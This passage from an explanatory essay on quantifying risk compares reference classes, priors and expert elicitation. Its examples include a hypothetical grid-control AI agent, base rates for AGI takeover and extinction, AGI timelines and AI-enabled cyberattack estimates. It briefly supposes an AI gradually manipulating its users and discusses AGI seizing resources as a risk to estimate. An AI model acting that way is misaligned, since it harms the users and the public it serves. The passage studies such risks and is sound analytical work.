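|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 2 trials | 25% | 16.7% | 1.5 |
| 0 failures in 20 trials | 4.5% | 2.4% | 1.9 |
| 0 failures in 200 trials | 0.50% | 0.25% | 2.0 |
| 10 failures in 200 trials | 5.4% | 5.2% | 1.04 |

If there are no failures, both estimates shrink as trials accumulate, but Laplace's stays about twice as high as the other. That ratio shrinks only when failures occur. A company with no failures therefore learns that its risk is low, but the exact figure still depends on the formula it picked.

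The top of the range also depends on the choice of prior. The builders' 90% range ends at 9%, which leaves a 5% chance that the true figure is higher. After 20 clean years, that point is 9.0% with the Jeffreys prior and 13.3% with Laplace's. The builders' 9% is therefore defensible, but so is an upper limit of 13.3%.

Neither prior uses any knowledge about power grids. Before the first trial, both give the agent a 50% chance of causing a major outage in its first year, which no engineer believes. A reference class can provide a better starting point. Suppose an analyst finds that 10% of roughly similar systems caused a major outage in their first year, and gives this finding as much weight as 10 years of experience with the agent itself. The finding then counts as one outage in 10 years. Adding 20 years without a major outage makes one outage in 30 years, or 3.3%. If the analyst instead gives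 the finding the weight of 40 years, the total is four outages in 60 years, or 6.7%. The agent meets the board's limit only under the first weighting, even though the base rate and the record are the same, because the weight depends on how closely the analyst thinks the other systems resemble this one.

The 20 simulated years may also need to count for less than real ones, because the simulator is milder than the real grid. If the analyst counts each as a quarter of a real year, the agent has only five clean years. Laplace's rule then gives 14.3%, the Jeffreys version gives 8.3%, and the upper bound rises to 45%. The analyst has to judge the weight from what the simulator leaves out, because no formula can supply it.

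Once a system is operating, its record can show that the starting assumptions were wrong. The FAA draft tells operators to keep the data from similar vehicles in the estimate and combine it with data from their own flights, since a few flights alone leave too much uncertainty. It also suggests that, after each failure, operators review the method if the last two failures came fewer than 1/(1.5 × *P*) flights apart, where *P* is the predicted chance of failure. At the builders' 3% a year, two major outages within 22 years would call for a review. That is slow for a grid, since a board would presumably want to reconsider after the first outage.

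### What rockets have that AI systems lack

The FAA could test whether experience matters because it had data on 67 early flights by new operators alone, all attempts at broadly the same task. No comparable data exist on the first years of unattended grid agents. The company could look at AI agents in other jobs, but these differ in their tasks, what they are allowed to control and who monitors them, and the choice of reference class can change the estimate more than the choice of formula. AI developers also replace their models often. If every significant upgrade reset the record, as it can for a rocket, many AI systems would never build up a long one.

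Rocket failures are also easy to recognise. Most are obvious, and the FAA has a definition for the rest, based on danger to the public. If a satellite stops working after a normal launch, that is not counted as a rocket failure. A rocket that strays from its planned path has failed even if it reaches orbit because its cargo was light, since the same fault could bring down a later flight with a heavier load. Engineers can settle such cases by comparing the flight with the path they calculated in advance.

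A major outage is nearly as obvious as an explosion, so the grid agent is one of the easier AI systems to keep a record for, but its near misses are harder to record. Suppose it sends a wrong command on a mild afternoon and nothing happens because demand is low. By the FAA's logic this should count as a failure, since the same command could cause an outage on a freezing evening. But the company has no calculated path to compare the command with, so someone would have to notice that it was wrong. If an AI system gradually manipulates its users, the harm is even harder to count, because there may be no single event to record and reviewers could disagree about whether it happened. When people miss failures like these, the base rate comes out too low, and collecting more cases in the same way does not correct it.

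## How the choice of reference class changes the answer

Suppose the grid company finds three records it could use to estimate a failure rate. Electricity companies have replaced a grid's control software 200 times, and two of those replacements led to a major outage within a year. Companies in other industries have let 30 AI agents run equipment unattended, and three of the agents caused a failure of similar severity in their first year. The third record is the agent's own 20 simulated years, which had no outages. (These numbers are invented.) The analyst applies Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each record.

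| Reference class (invented numbers) | Record | Estimate | Within the board's 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacements of grid control software | 2 in 200 | 1.5% | Yes |
| Unattended AI agents in other industries | 3 in 30 | 12.5% | No |
| The agent's simulated years | 0 in 20 | 4.5% | Yes |

The agent belongs to all of these classes, yet the highest estimate is more than eight times the lowest. The choice of formula matters much less here. The Jeffreys prior changes the estimates to 1.2%, 11.3% and 2.4%, but the answers in the last column stay the same.

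Each reference class has a good argument against it. The earlier control software did the same job as the agent, but it followed rules that engineers had written and could read. The AI agents in other industries are unpredictable in much the same way as this one, but none of them has run a power grid. The simulated years test the agent itself, but the simulator's storms are too mild.

### Why counting cannot pick the class

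The logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1866, and philosophers now call it the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, state it exactly. Analysts can measure how often an outcome *F* occurs in a large enough group, but they cannot measure its probability for a single member. The problem arises when a case belongs to two groups, *S*₁ and *S*₂, neither of which lies wholly inside the other, and the rates differ:

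Pr(*F* | *S*₁) ≠ Pr(*F* | *S*₂)

When one reference class lies inside another, the analyst can follow the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's rule and use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. An insurer with accident rates for all drivers and for 20-year-old drivers would use the rate for 20-year-olds when the customer is 20. The rule doesn't help the grid company choose between "new grid control software" and "unattended AI agents", because neither class lies inside the other and no past system belongs to both.

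Roth and Tolbert illustrate the problem with an old puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid, so there seems to be a 99% chance that a man called Alfred sneaked in. But Alfred is a former Boy Scout, and 9 of the 10 scouts there paid, which suggests 10%. He is also Canadian, and 2 of the 3 Canadians paid, which suggests 33%. Nobody else there was both. (As it happens, these counts prove that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payments, only ten people paid, and Alfred is the only person who could be in both groups. If eleven people had paid, the puzzle would stand.)

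It is tempting to think that the problem affects only people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main definitions run into it as well:

- On the classical definition, a probability is the share of equally possible outcomes that are favourable. Someone has to decide which outcomes to list as equally possible.
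- On the logical definition, it is how strongly the evidence supports a claim. The answer depends on which evidence the analyst includes.
- On the propensity definition, it is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. The analyst has to say which features of the set-up would stay the same if someone repeated it.
- On the subjective definition, it is a degree of belief. If beliefs should match known frequencies, the analyst still needs to know which frequencies.

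A subjectivist can avoid the problem by requiring only that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other. But then 1% and 90% are equally acceptable estimates for the grid agent, which doesn't help the board. Hájek instead treats every probability as conditional. The chance of an outage is 1.5% given that the agent is new control software and 12.5% given that it is an unattended AI agent, and these statements don't contradict each other. The board still has to act on one of the numbers, though, and Hájek concedes that this part of the problem remains.

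Forecasters who make many predictions can use outcomes to help resolve disagreements between models. Suppose two hospital models predict which patients will need to return. Both match the hospital's records on average, but they disagree about many individual patients. Roth and Tolbert propose grouping the patients to whom one model gives a clearly higher chance of returning than the other does. The hospital can treat this group as a new reference class and count how many of its patients return. The models can't both be right about the group's average, so the hospital corrects whichever is wrong and repeats the process until the two rarely disagree. The method needs many cases in the disputed group. The grid company has only one agent, but a regulator with records from hundreds of unattended agents could use the method.

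### Reference classes for extinction caused by AI

The estimates vary much more when the question is whether AI could cause human extinction. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects base rates for this question. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person can, and the paper focuses on versions that surpass people. The table gives the results for the first 50 years of such a system.

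| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that met a more capable newcomer | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that could have looked threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | 0% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

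Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the species, then to the known threats, and much less to the others. The resulting estimates for extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough and asks readers to adjust the numbers, but it is still useful because it sets out the choices that produce them.

The species class gives the widest range of estimates. About half of all species of megafauna, or very large animals, died out after humans reached them. If people facing AGI are like a random species of megafauna facing humans, their chance of extinction is about 50%. But humans are only one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. The average for a great ape is therefore about 6%, and for one of the 450 species of primate it is 0.1%. Only the definition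 of a "more capable newcomer" differs between these estimates. Freitas-Groff points out that humans, who caused the extinctions, are probably also the most intelligent of these species. If so, including the other primates in the average would understate the danger.

An analyst who uses human-caused extinctions as the reference class still has to choose which regions to count. Humans seem to have wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had long lived alongside them or their ancestors. An analyst who expects AI to improve abruptly would pick the first range, and one who expects gradual progress would pick the second. Either choice relies on a forecast about AI that the reference class was supposed to help make.

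The estimate from past inventions depends on how they are counted. No invention has ended humanity, so Freitas-Groff used the Jeffreys prior, which gives a probability of 1/(2*n* + 2) that the next one will, where *n* is the number of inventions so far. Counting each threatening invention separately gives 0.6%. Grouping similar inventions into categories makes *n* much smaller and gives 5%. The record also could not include an invention that caused extinction, because nobody would be left to count it.

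For AI systems, Freitas-Groff fitted curves to the number of deaths in recorded incidents and extended them to eight billion. Bell-shaped curves gave an annual chance of zero for that many deaths. A Pareto curve, which allows for much larger extremes, gave a chance of up to 1 in 10,000. None of the curves passed a goodness-of-fit test, and Freitas-Groff advises great scepticism about all of them.

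### Control of resources

Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of people's current resources that would come under AGI's control. The estimates range from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%, far higher than those for extinction. Much of the difference arises because nobody has observed human extinction, whereas new technologies have transformed society several times, and humans and their organisations have taken over a large part of the world's resources.

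These figures depend on what the analyst measures as well as on the class. Humans use about half of the world's land, but they and their livestock make up only about 0.02% of the mass of living things. Corporations hold more than half of the world's assets, and governments about 9%. Some of the estimates are shares of resources, while others are chances that an invention transforms the world. Control by AI might increase what people can achieve, so a high figure isn't necessarily bad news and can't be used as the chance of a catastrophe.

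Critics call this kind of exercise "reference class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a new class that suits its view. Freitas-Groff agrees that there are many possible classes, but replies that some are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a given number. For example, anyone defending an extinction risk above 50% from these records must rely on the megafauna. This helps the two sides identify where they disagree, but it doesn't settle who is right.

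### Reference classes for when AGI arrives

The choice of class matters just as much for questions about timing. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson estimated the chance that someone would build AGI by the end of 2036, deliberately ignoring how AI works and how close it seemed to human ability. The main calculation treats each year since 1956, when AI research began as a field, as a failed attempt to build AGI.

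Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but it starts from an absurd place. As Epoch AI explains in *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), it implies that the founders of the field should have expected a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a lower starting chance taken from other ambitious projects. If that chance is 1/*N* and researchers have already failed for *n* years, the chance that they succeed within the next *m* years is:

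*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

By the end of 2020, researchers had failed for 64 years and had 16 left before the deadline. With Davidson's preferred setting for how quickly failures should change the estimate, their chance of success is 16/(*N* + 79). Davidson used four reference classes to choose *N*.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
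| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to build | 1/3,000 to 1/50 | 0.5% to 12% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 7.7% |
| Major technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 8.9% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6.4% |

Davidson considered the ambitious technologies the most relevant class, but the evidence for that class was a list of 11 successes, which leaves out the fields that failed. The conjectures had the best data but were the least relevant. The technologies under development in 2020 served mainly as a check. If scientists were pursuing ten of them and each had a high chance of success, the world would see several such breakthroughs every decade, and it doesn't.

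Davidson settled on about 1/300, which gives 4%. Defining an attempt by growth in research effort instead of calendar years raised the central estimate to 8%, and defining it by growth in computing power raised it to 15%. After weighting these versions and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, Davidson arrived at 8%, with plausible values from 1% to 18%.

If a badly chosen reference class gives a low starting estimate, 64 years of failure barely change it. Someone who begins with an annual chance of 1/1,000 ends up with 1/1,064, so their answer depends almost entirely on the class they chose. Epoch AI also concludes that the choice of classes makes a very big difference to the result. Davidson's 8% was a starting point for a forecast. It would be a poor final estimate today, because Davidson left out all evidence about what AI systems can do, and far more of that evidence exists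 now than in 2021.

### What to do with several classes

The grid analyst could report all three estimates and tell the board that the risk is between 1.5% and 12.5%. This would show the board how much the estimate depends on the reference class. But the board would still not have a single estimate, and it might mistake those figures for limits on the true risk. Each estimate has its own uncertainty, and whoever lists the classes can widen the range by adding a far-fetched one.

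Weighting the classes gives the board a single number, as it did for Freitas-Groff and Davidson. With equal weights, the grid estimates average 6.2%, so the agent fails. It also fails whenever the class of unattended AI agents gets more than about 21% of the weight and the other two classes split the rest equally. Weights are a matter of judgment, but the engineers can argue more easily and precisely about whether that class deserves a fifth of the weight than about whether the agent is "like" other AI.

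The type of average also changes the answer. Freitas-Groff gets 4% from an arithmetic mean and 0.03% from a geometric mean, using the same classes and broadly the same weights. The geometric mean multiplies the odds together and takes a root, which gives very small estimates much more influence. For the grid agent, the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 4.5%, which passes. An analyst who thinks that one of the classes is the right comparison, but doesn't know which, should use the arithmetic mean, because the weights are then the chances that each class is the right one. Freitas-Groff took the geometric mean from advice on pooling different people's forecasts, which is a different problem.

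Combining the two records is worse than using either alone. It gives 5 outages in 250 cases, or 2.4% by Laplace's rule, but only because the records include many more software replacements than AI agents. Combining them assumes that a replacement of ordinary software is as informative about the agent as another unattended AI agent would be.

A cautious board could use the reference class with the highest estimate, 12.5%, when a mistake would be disastrous and waiting would do little harm. However, that class is often small, so bad luck can raise its estimate a lot. One fewer failure among the 30 AI agents would have lowered the estimate to 9.4%. A class made up of one system that failed gives 67%, so a board that always uses the highest estimate needs to set a minimum class size. Otherwise, a determined opponent could block any project by proposing such a class.

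The remaining option is to fix the class in advance. The FAA does this in part with its rule on similar vehicles, and the UK Treasury did it with its project categories. A fixed class can still be wrong, but nobody can pick it to get the answer they want. The grid company would probably do best to write down its classes and weights before anyone looks up the outcomes, and then show the board the separate estimates next to the average.

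### Whether governments should use these numbers

A weighted average of doubtful comparisons can look like a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not use estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. They don't object to such forecasts as research, or to companies using them privately. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

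1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, so it may act on a probability only if someone can justify it.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with a record of similar events, a reliable theory, or personal judgment backed by a good track record.
3. No past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI.
4. Nobody has a reliable theory of how likely it is.
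5. Forecasters' judgments differ enormously, and their track records can't show whose judgment to trust.
6. Governments therefore shouldn't base policy on these probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider several of the same classes as Freitas-Groff, including animal extinctions, and say that we can learn nothing from them about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This is mostly fair, since the megafauna record begins after the dangerous species has arrived and so can't show how likely its arrival was. But "nothing" is too strong. Some people argue that any highly intelligent being will tend to seize resources, and Freitas-Groff notes that the record of intelligent species tests that claim. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree and that no reference class is ever clearly correct. Their third premise therefore needs a cutoff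 below which a comparison is too weak to use, and they don't say where it is.

The premise about theory is stronger. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact without having observed one, because they have counted thousands of small impacts, know how the frequency of impacts falls as size increases, and can estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has an equivalent relationship for AI, because the outcome depends on technical progress and government decisions.

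The fifth premise rests partly on a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median estimate of AI extinction risk by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with excellent forecasting records. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that those records can't show which estimate is better, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to a question this different. They also argue that scoring rules barely penalize overstating tiny risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better on one common scoring rule. Their calculation has the two forecasters predicting different events, which adds a lot of noise. If both predicted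 the same events, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, which is still far more than people make.

Defenders of forecasting reply that everyone is estimating the risk anyway. Someone who calls it "negligible" has also made a forecast, but listeners will interpret that word differently. Numbers also make changes in opinion easier to see. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the community's estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. Some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade.

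The Ukraine example is good evidence that people communicate better with numbers than with adjectives, but it doesn't answer the fifth premise, because invasions have a long history and the question had an answer within months. Defenders make a more relevant suggestion when they propose scoring people on nearer events, such as how fast AI improves. A forecaster who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress has probably misunderstood something that also matters for the larger question. But someone could predict every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about whether people will lose control of AI.

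Another reply is that if nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, nobody can justify one in a million either, and a government that does nothing is acting as though the risk were low. This seems right, and it means that much of the dispute is about the first premise and who should bear the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who want restrictions, such as a ban on openly releasing AI models, which would disadvantage many people. Their position is less convincing for measures that impose little burden, such as requiring companies to report accidents. For the grid agent, most people would place the burden of proof on the company. It wants to expose the public to a new danger, so it can't win approval by pointing out that nobody can justify an estimate of the risk.

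### "AI is different"

Narayanan and Kapoor reject base rates that could make AI look dangerous, on the grounds that there has never been anything like AI. People who believe AI is dangerous often give the same reason for rejecting base rates that make it look safe, such as the record of past technologies, none of which ended humanity.

Some sceptics complained in 2026 that this reply can defeat any evidence. It concerns a future superintelligence, which no historical sample can include. If a critic names an obstacle, such as slow factories or cautious regulators, someone can answer that a sufficiently intelligent system could find a way around it. And because nobody has specified the system in detail, they can assume it differs from any precedent in whatever way they need. On this view, a person who reasons like this will never have to change their mind, which would help explain why people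 with the same facts can arrive at risks of 1% and 50%. The sceptics add that historians still disagree about the causes of events with full archives, such as the end of slavery, so confident deductions about a system that doesn't exist deserve even less trust.

AI differs from earlier technologies in some important ways. Electricity and television didn't automate all mental work, but they had no clear way to do so. AI performs mental tasks directly, so the history of those technologies is weak evidence about whether AI will automate such work. That history may be much better evidence about how quickly businesses will adopt AI, since adoption still depends on the same offices and budgets. For some questions, such as whether people could lose control of very capable AI, there may be no good alternative to reasoning from concepts, despite its faults.

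Both sides have a point, so it is better to judge each claimed difference separately. A claim is useful if it specifies the difference, whether it raises or lowers the risk, and what observation would count against the claim. In the grid example, an engineer might object to the 1.5% from software replacements because the agent can issue commands that nobody planned for. That objection is specific, it implies a higher risk, and the company can check it by counting such commands in the simulator. If the builders object to the 12.5% from other AI agents only because theirs is "a completely different kind of system", the analyst has no reason yet to give that class less weight.

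## Asking experts for estimates and adjusting for novelty

The grid company's records give estimates between 1.5% and 12.5%, but none of the records covers an AI agent running a power grid in an ice storm. An engineer who has kept a grid going through several such storms, or a tester who has watched AI agents fail at long tasks, knows things that aren't in the records. Expert elicitation is a way to use that knowledge. It follows a set procedure because people who simply name a number are usually too sure of it, and a group that talks first tends to drift towards the estimate of whoever speaks with the most authority.

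### Splitting the question

To estimate how likely the agent is to cause a major outage, an expert has to think about weather, software and equipment all at once. An analyst can split the question by asking how likely unusual conditions are this year, how likely the agent is to send a bad command in those conditions, and how likely the protective equipment is to then fail to contain the damage. Multiplying the answers gives the chance of an outage by that route, provided each answer assumes the earlier steps have happened.

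Splitting a question into steps can go too far. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that smaller questions are easier to answer and show which step matters most, but that a list of steps always leaves out some routes to the harm. An expert answering the broader question might allow for those routes without naming them. Experts may also picture different events at each step, in which case multiplying their estimates gives a probability for a scenario that none of them had in mind. Murray and colleagues stop splitting once a specialist could reasonably estimate each part.

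The experts then need some training, because knowing about storms or malware doesn't make someone good at estimating probabilities. Murray and colleagues give them base rates, accounts of past cases and short calibration exercises. They also bring in people with strong forecasting records to question the experts' reasoning.

### Estimating twice

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts write down their estimates privately, a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts estimate again. The rounds continue until the estimates stop changing much. The anonymity lets a junior engineer disagree with a famous one.

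Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed tests of the Delphi method in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in two. They were also more accurate than ordinary group discussion in five of eight comparisons and less accurate in one. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods, so the gain may come from using any structured method.

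The AI studies below use a newer variant called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts study the question and answer it alone, talk to each other directly, and then answer again alone. They don't have to agree, and the analyst combines their second answers. The discussion is meant to let them share evidence and discover where they have read the question differently. Anca Hanea and colleagues reported in 2016 that the discussion made answers more accurate.

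### Asking for a range

IDEA also prescribes how to ask for each number. The expert answers four questions in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that your range contains the true value?

If an analyst demands a 90% range, most people give one that is too narrow. Here the expert chooses the range first and then says how far to trust it. Since different experts will state different levels of confidence, *c*, the analyst has to convert the ranges to a common level. A simple way is to stretch each side in proportion:

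lower end = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × 90% / *c*

upper end = best guess + (highest − best guess) × 90% / *c*

Suppose an engineer says that the grid agent's risk is between 1% and 5%, with a best guess of 2%, and is 60% confident in that range. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 1.5 (90/60), which gives 0.5% to 6.5%. The method is crude, and for small probabilities it can put the lower end below zero, in which case the analyst has to set it to zero.

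In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010), Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four questions on 79 specialists in public health and ecology. When converted to 80% confidence, their ranges contained the true value about 68% of the time, so the specialists were still overconfident, though less so than in earlier studies with other formats. Leaving out the fourth question seemed to make the ranges worse, but the samples were too small to say by how much.

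### Weighting experts by test questions

Even well-trained experts differ in skill, and Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, devised a way to measure the difference. Each expert gives ranges for about ten test questions whose answers the analyst knows and the expert doesn't. If an expert's 90% ranges miss four answers out of ten, a calibrated person would miss at least that many only about 1.3% of the time. Cooke's method turns such mismatches into a calibration score, then multiplies it by a score for how narrow the ranges are to get the expert's weight. Narrowness counts because a calibrated expert who gives enormous ranges isn't much help. Experts with very poor calibration get no weight, though their reasoning may still be useful.

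In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke compared these weights with equal weights across 33 professional studies. They set the weights using most of the test questions and checked the results on the rest. Cooke's weights did better in 26 studies on a measure that combined accuracy and narrowness. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and the combined estimate was somewhat less well calibrated than with equal weights. The case for Cooke's weights is therefore mixed for an assessor who mainly worries about a range being too narrow.

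The method also needs test questions that resemble the real one. The grid company could ask its experts about failures of AI agents in other industries or about equipment damage in past storms, but it has no questions with known answers about unattended grid agents. The AI studies described next gave every expert equal weight.

### A pilot study on malware

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts about one step of a cyberattack on a large American company. The experts estimated how likely a criminal group with an AI model of a given ability is to succeed in creating and deploying its malware. They saw professional forecasters' earlier estimate that the chance without AI was 25%.

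The study defined the model's ability using five hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. The table gives the second estimates of the five experts who answered for every puzzle. They worked in two groups that did not talk to each other.

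| Time the fastest human team needed for the puzzle | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

Murray and colleagues summarise the results as a 30% to 35% chance of success with the models available at the time, rising to between 40% and 65% with a model that can solve the whole benchmark. The average for the hardest puzzle is 58%, but the closest individual answer was nearly 12 points away, so the average alone would wrongly suggest a moderate consensus. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill and that a model this good would supply it. Group B thought that real malware work is messier than any puzzle, so solving puzzles is weak evidence that a model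 can help with it.

Discussion widened the gap between the two groups. On the four-hour puzzle, group A's average rose from 52% to 58%, while group B's fell from 33.5% to 33%. Answers within each group moved closer together, so each group looked more certain, although nobody had produced new data about malware. If all the experts had talked together, they might at least have found out what they disagreed about.

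Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number just seen, is harder to detect here. For the easiest puzzle, all seven participating experts gave final estimates between 25.5% and 30%. They may have been right that such a model adds little, or they may have been reluctant to move far from the starting figure of 25%. A second panel with a different starting figure would have helped distinguish these explanations. Some participants also felt pulled to raise their estimate with each puzzle, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

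The sample was small, and the question was unclear to some experts. Two misread it, so the researchers dropped their answers. Others asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once.

### A model of a whole attack

In December 2025 the same research group, SaferAI, published a much larger exercise. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. One covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's data and demand payment. The yearly damage without AI is roughly:

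10 criminal groups × 200 attacks each × 6.4% chance of success × $0.8 million per success = $102 million

The experts then estimated how each factor would change if criminals had a model that could solve puzzles up to a given difficulty. With ten factors and five levels of ability, each expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons, and then repeat them all after a discussion. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part.

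To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies them. It repeats this many thousands of times. Drawing all the factors from the same expert keeps a pessimist's answers together. It also keeps the disagreement between experts in the result, much of which would be lost if their answers were averaged first.

The nine experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't go above 100%. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. The average of the combined estimates was higher than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes because a minority of very high values raised it.

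Experts should probably give wider ranges when their estimates are far from everyone else's. To check whether they did, Murray and colleagues calculated the correlation, for each expert, between the width of the ranges and the distance from the group's average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts seemed to recognise when they were outliers, while others were just as confident as usual. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was only a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

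### Simulated experts

A single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues used human experts only for the ransomware model. For the other eight, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. The table shows some of its estimates for the ransomware model, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

| Factor | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves the hardest puzzles |
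|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting into the network | 66% (18% to 93%) | 77% (25% to 92%) |
| Chance of spreading through it | 70% (45% to 86%) | 71% (46% to 89%) |
| Number of criminal groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m to $1.53m) |

The ranges in the two columns overlap almost entirely. The most likely values for the AI of 2025 and for a much stronger AI differ by far less than the width of the ranges, so we can learn very little from these estimates about how much more dangerous the stronger AI would be.

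The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times theirs. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more, perhaps only because one AI model playing five people doesn't produce five independent opinions. Unlike the human experts, they did not become steadily less certain as the imagined AI moved further beyond anything that existed.

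Narrow ranges can also distort the central result. In two of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage fell when criminals gained access to the AI available at the time. One reason was that the simulated experts thought clumsy AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker. They also replaced some wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrower ones, which lowered the averages, just as widening the range for the grid agent raised its average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

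Agreement between simulated panels and human experts wouldn't prove much, since nobody knows whether the experts are right. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) partly avoids this problem by also comparing the panels' estimates with observable results from three cybersecurity benchmarks.

### Why estimates for biology rest more on judgement

A panel of experts can estimate the final harm directly, without modelling. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, the panel gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, assuming that current trends continue. It still put every area above 5% when it assumed practical countermeasures. These figures are less startling than they sound because the definition of catastrophic includes losses of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths. Anterola,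 Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion a year. If losses from separate attacks count together, AI could reach the catastrophic level by increasing them by a fifth for one year.

That $500 billion is itself uncertain, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but it gives experts a starting point. Anterola and colleagues want companies' capability thresholds to share a common minimum, though any company could set stricter ones. For attacks that people carry out with AI's help, they would base that minimum on expected harm, which is the number of attacks multiplied by the chance of success and the harm per success. For cyberattacks, they can compare the total with surveys of victims and with the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024. Tests on simulated networks provide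 some evidence of what AI can do. The figures for how much AI adds are still assumptions, which they would like to replace with results from the IDEA protocol.

For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but conclude that the evidence is "too thin to support a quantitative floor". There are hardly any attacks to count. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent ones puts an upper limit on the baseline risk, but as with the grid agent's clean record in the simulator, the estimate still depends heavily on the starting assumption. Experts on biological weapons must therefore supply almost every number in the formula, while experts on cybercrime mostly adjust existing numbers. The panels will probably also be smaller, because fewer people know both biology and AI well.

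A range for biological risk should therefore usually be wider than one for cybercrime, and two careful panels could produce very different estimates. Experts can still estimate the biological risk, which isn't necessarily lower.

### Adjusting for novelty

All these procedures collect expert opinion, but experts have also learned from earlier systems. Analysts have several ways to ask them to adjust their estimates for novelty.

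The mildest option is to ask for the extreme values before the best guess, as IDEA does, so that the expert doesn't settle on a number and then add a little on each side. The 2010 tests support the four questions as a set, but they are weaker evidence for the order, since the shorter version also asked for the extremes first.

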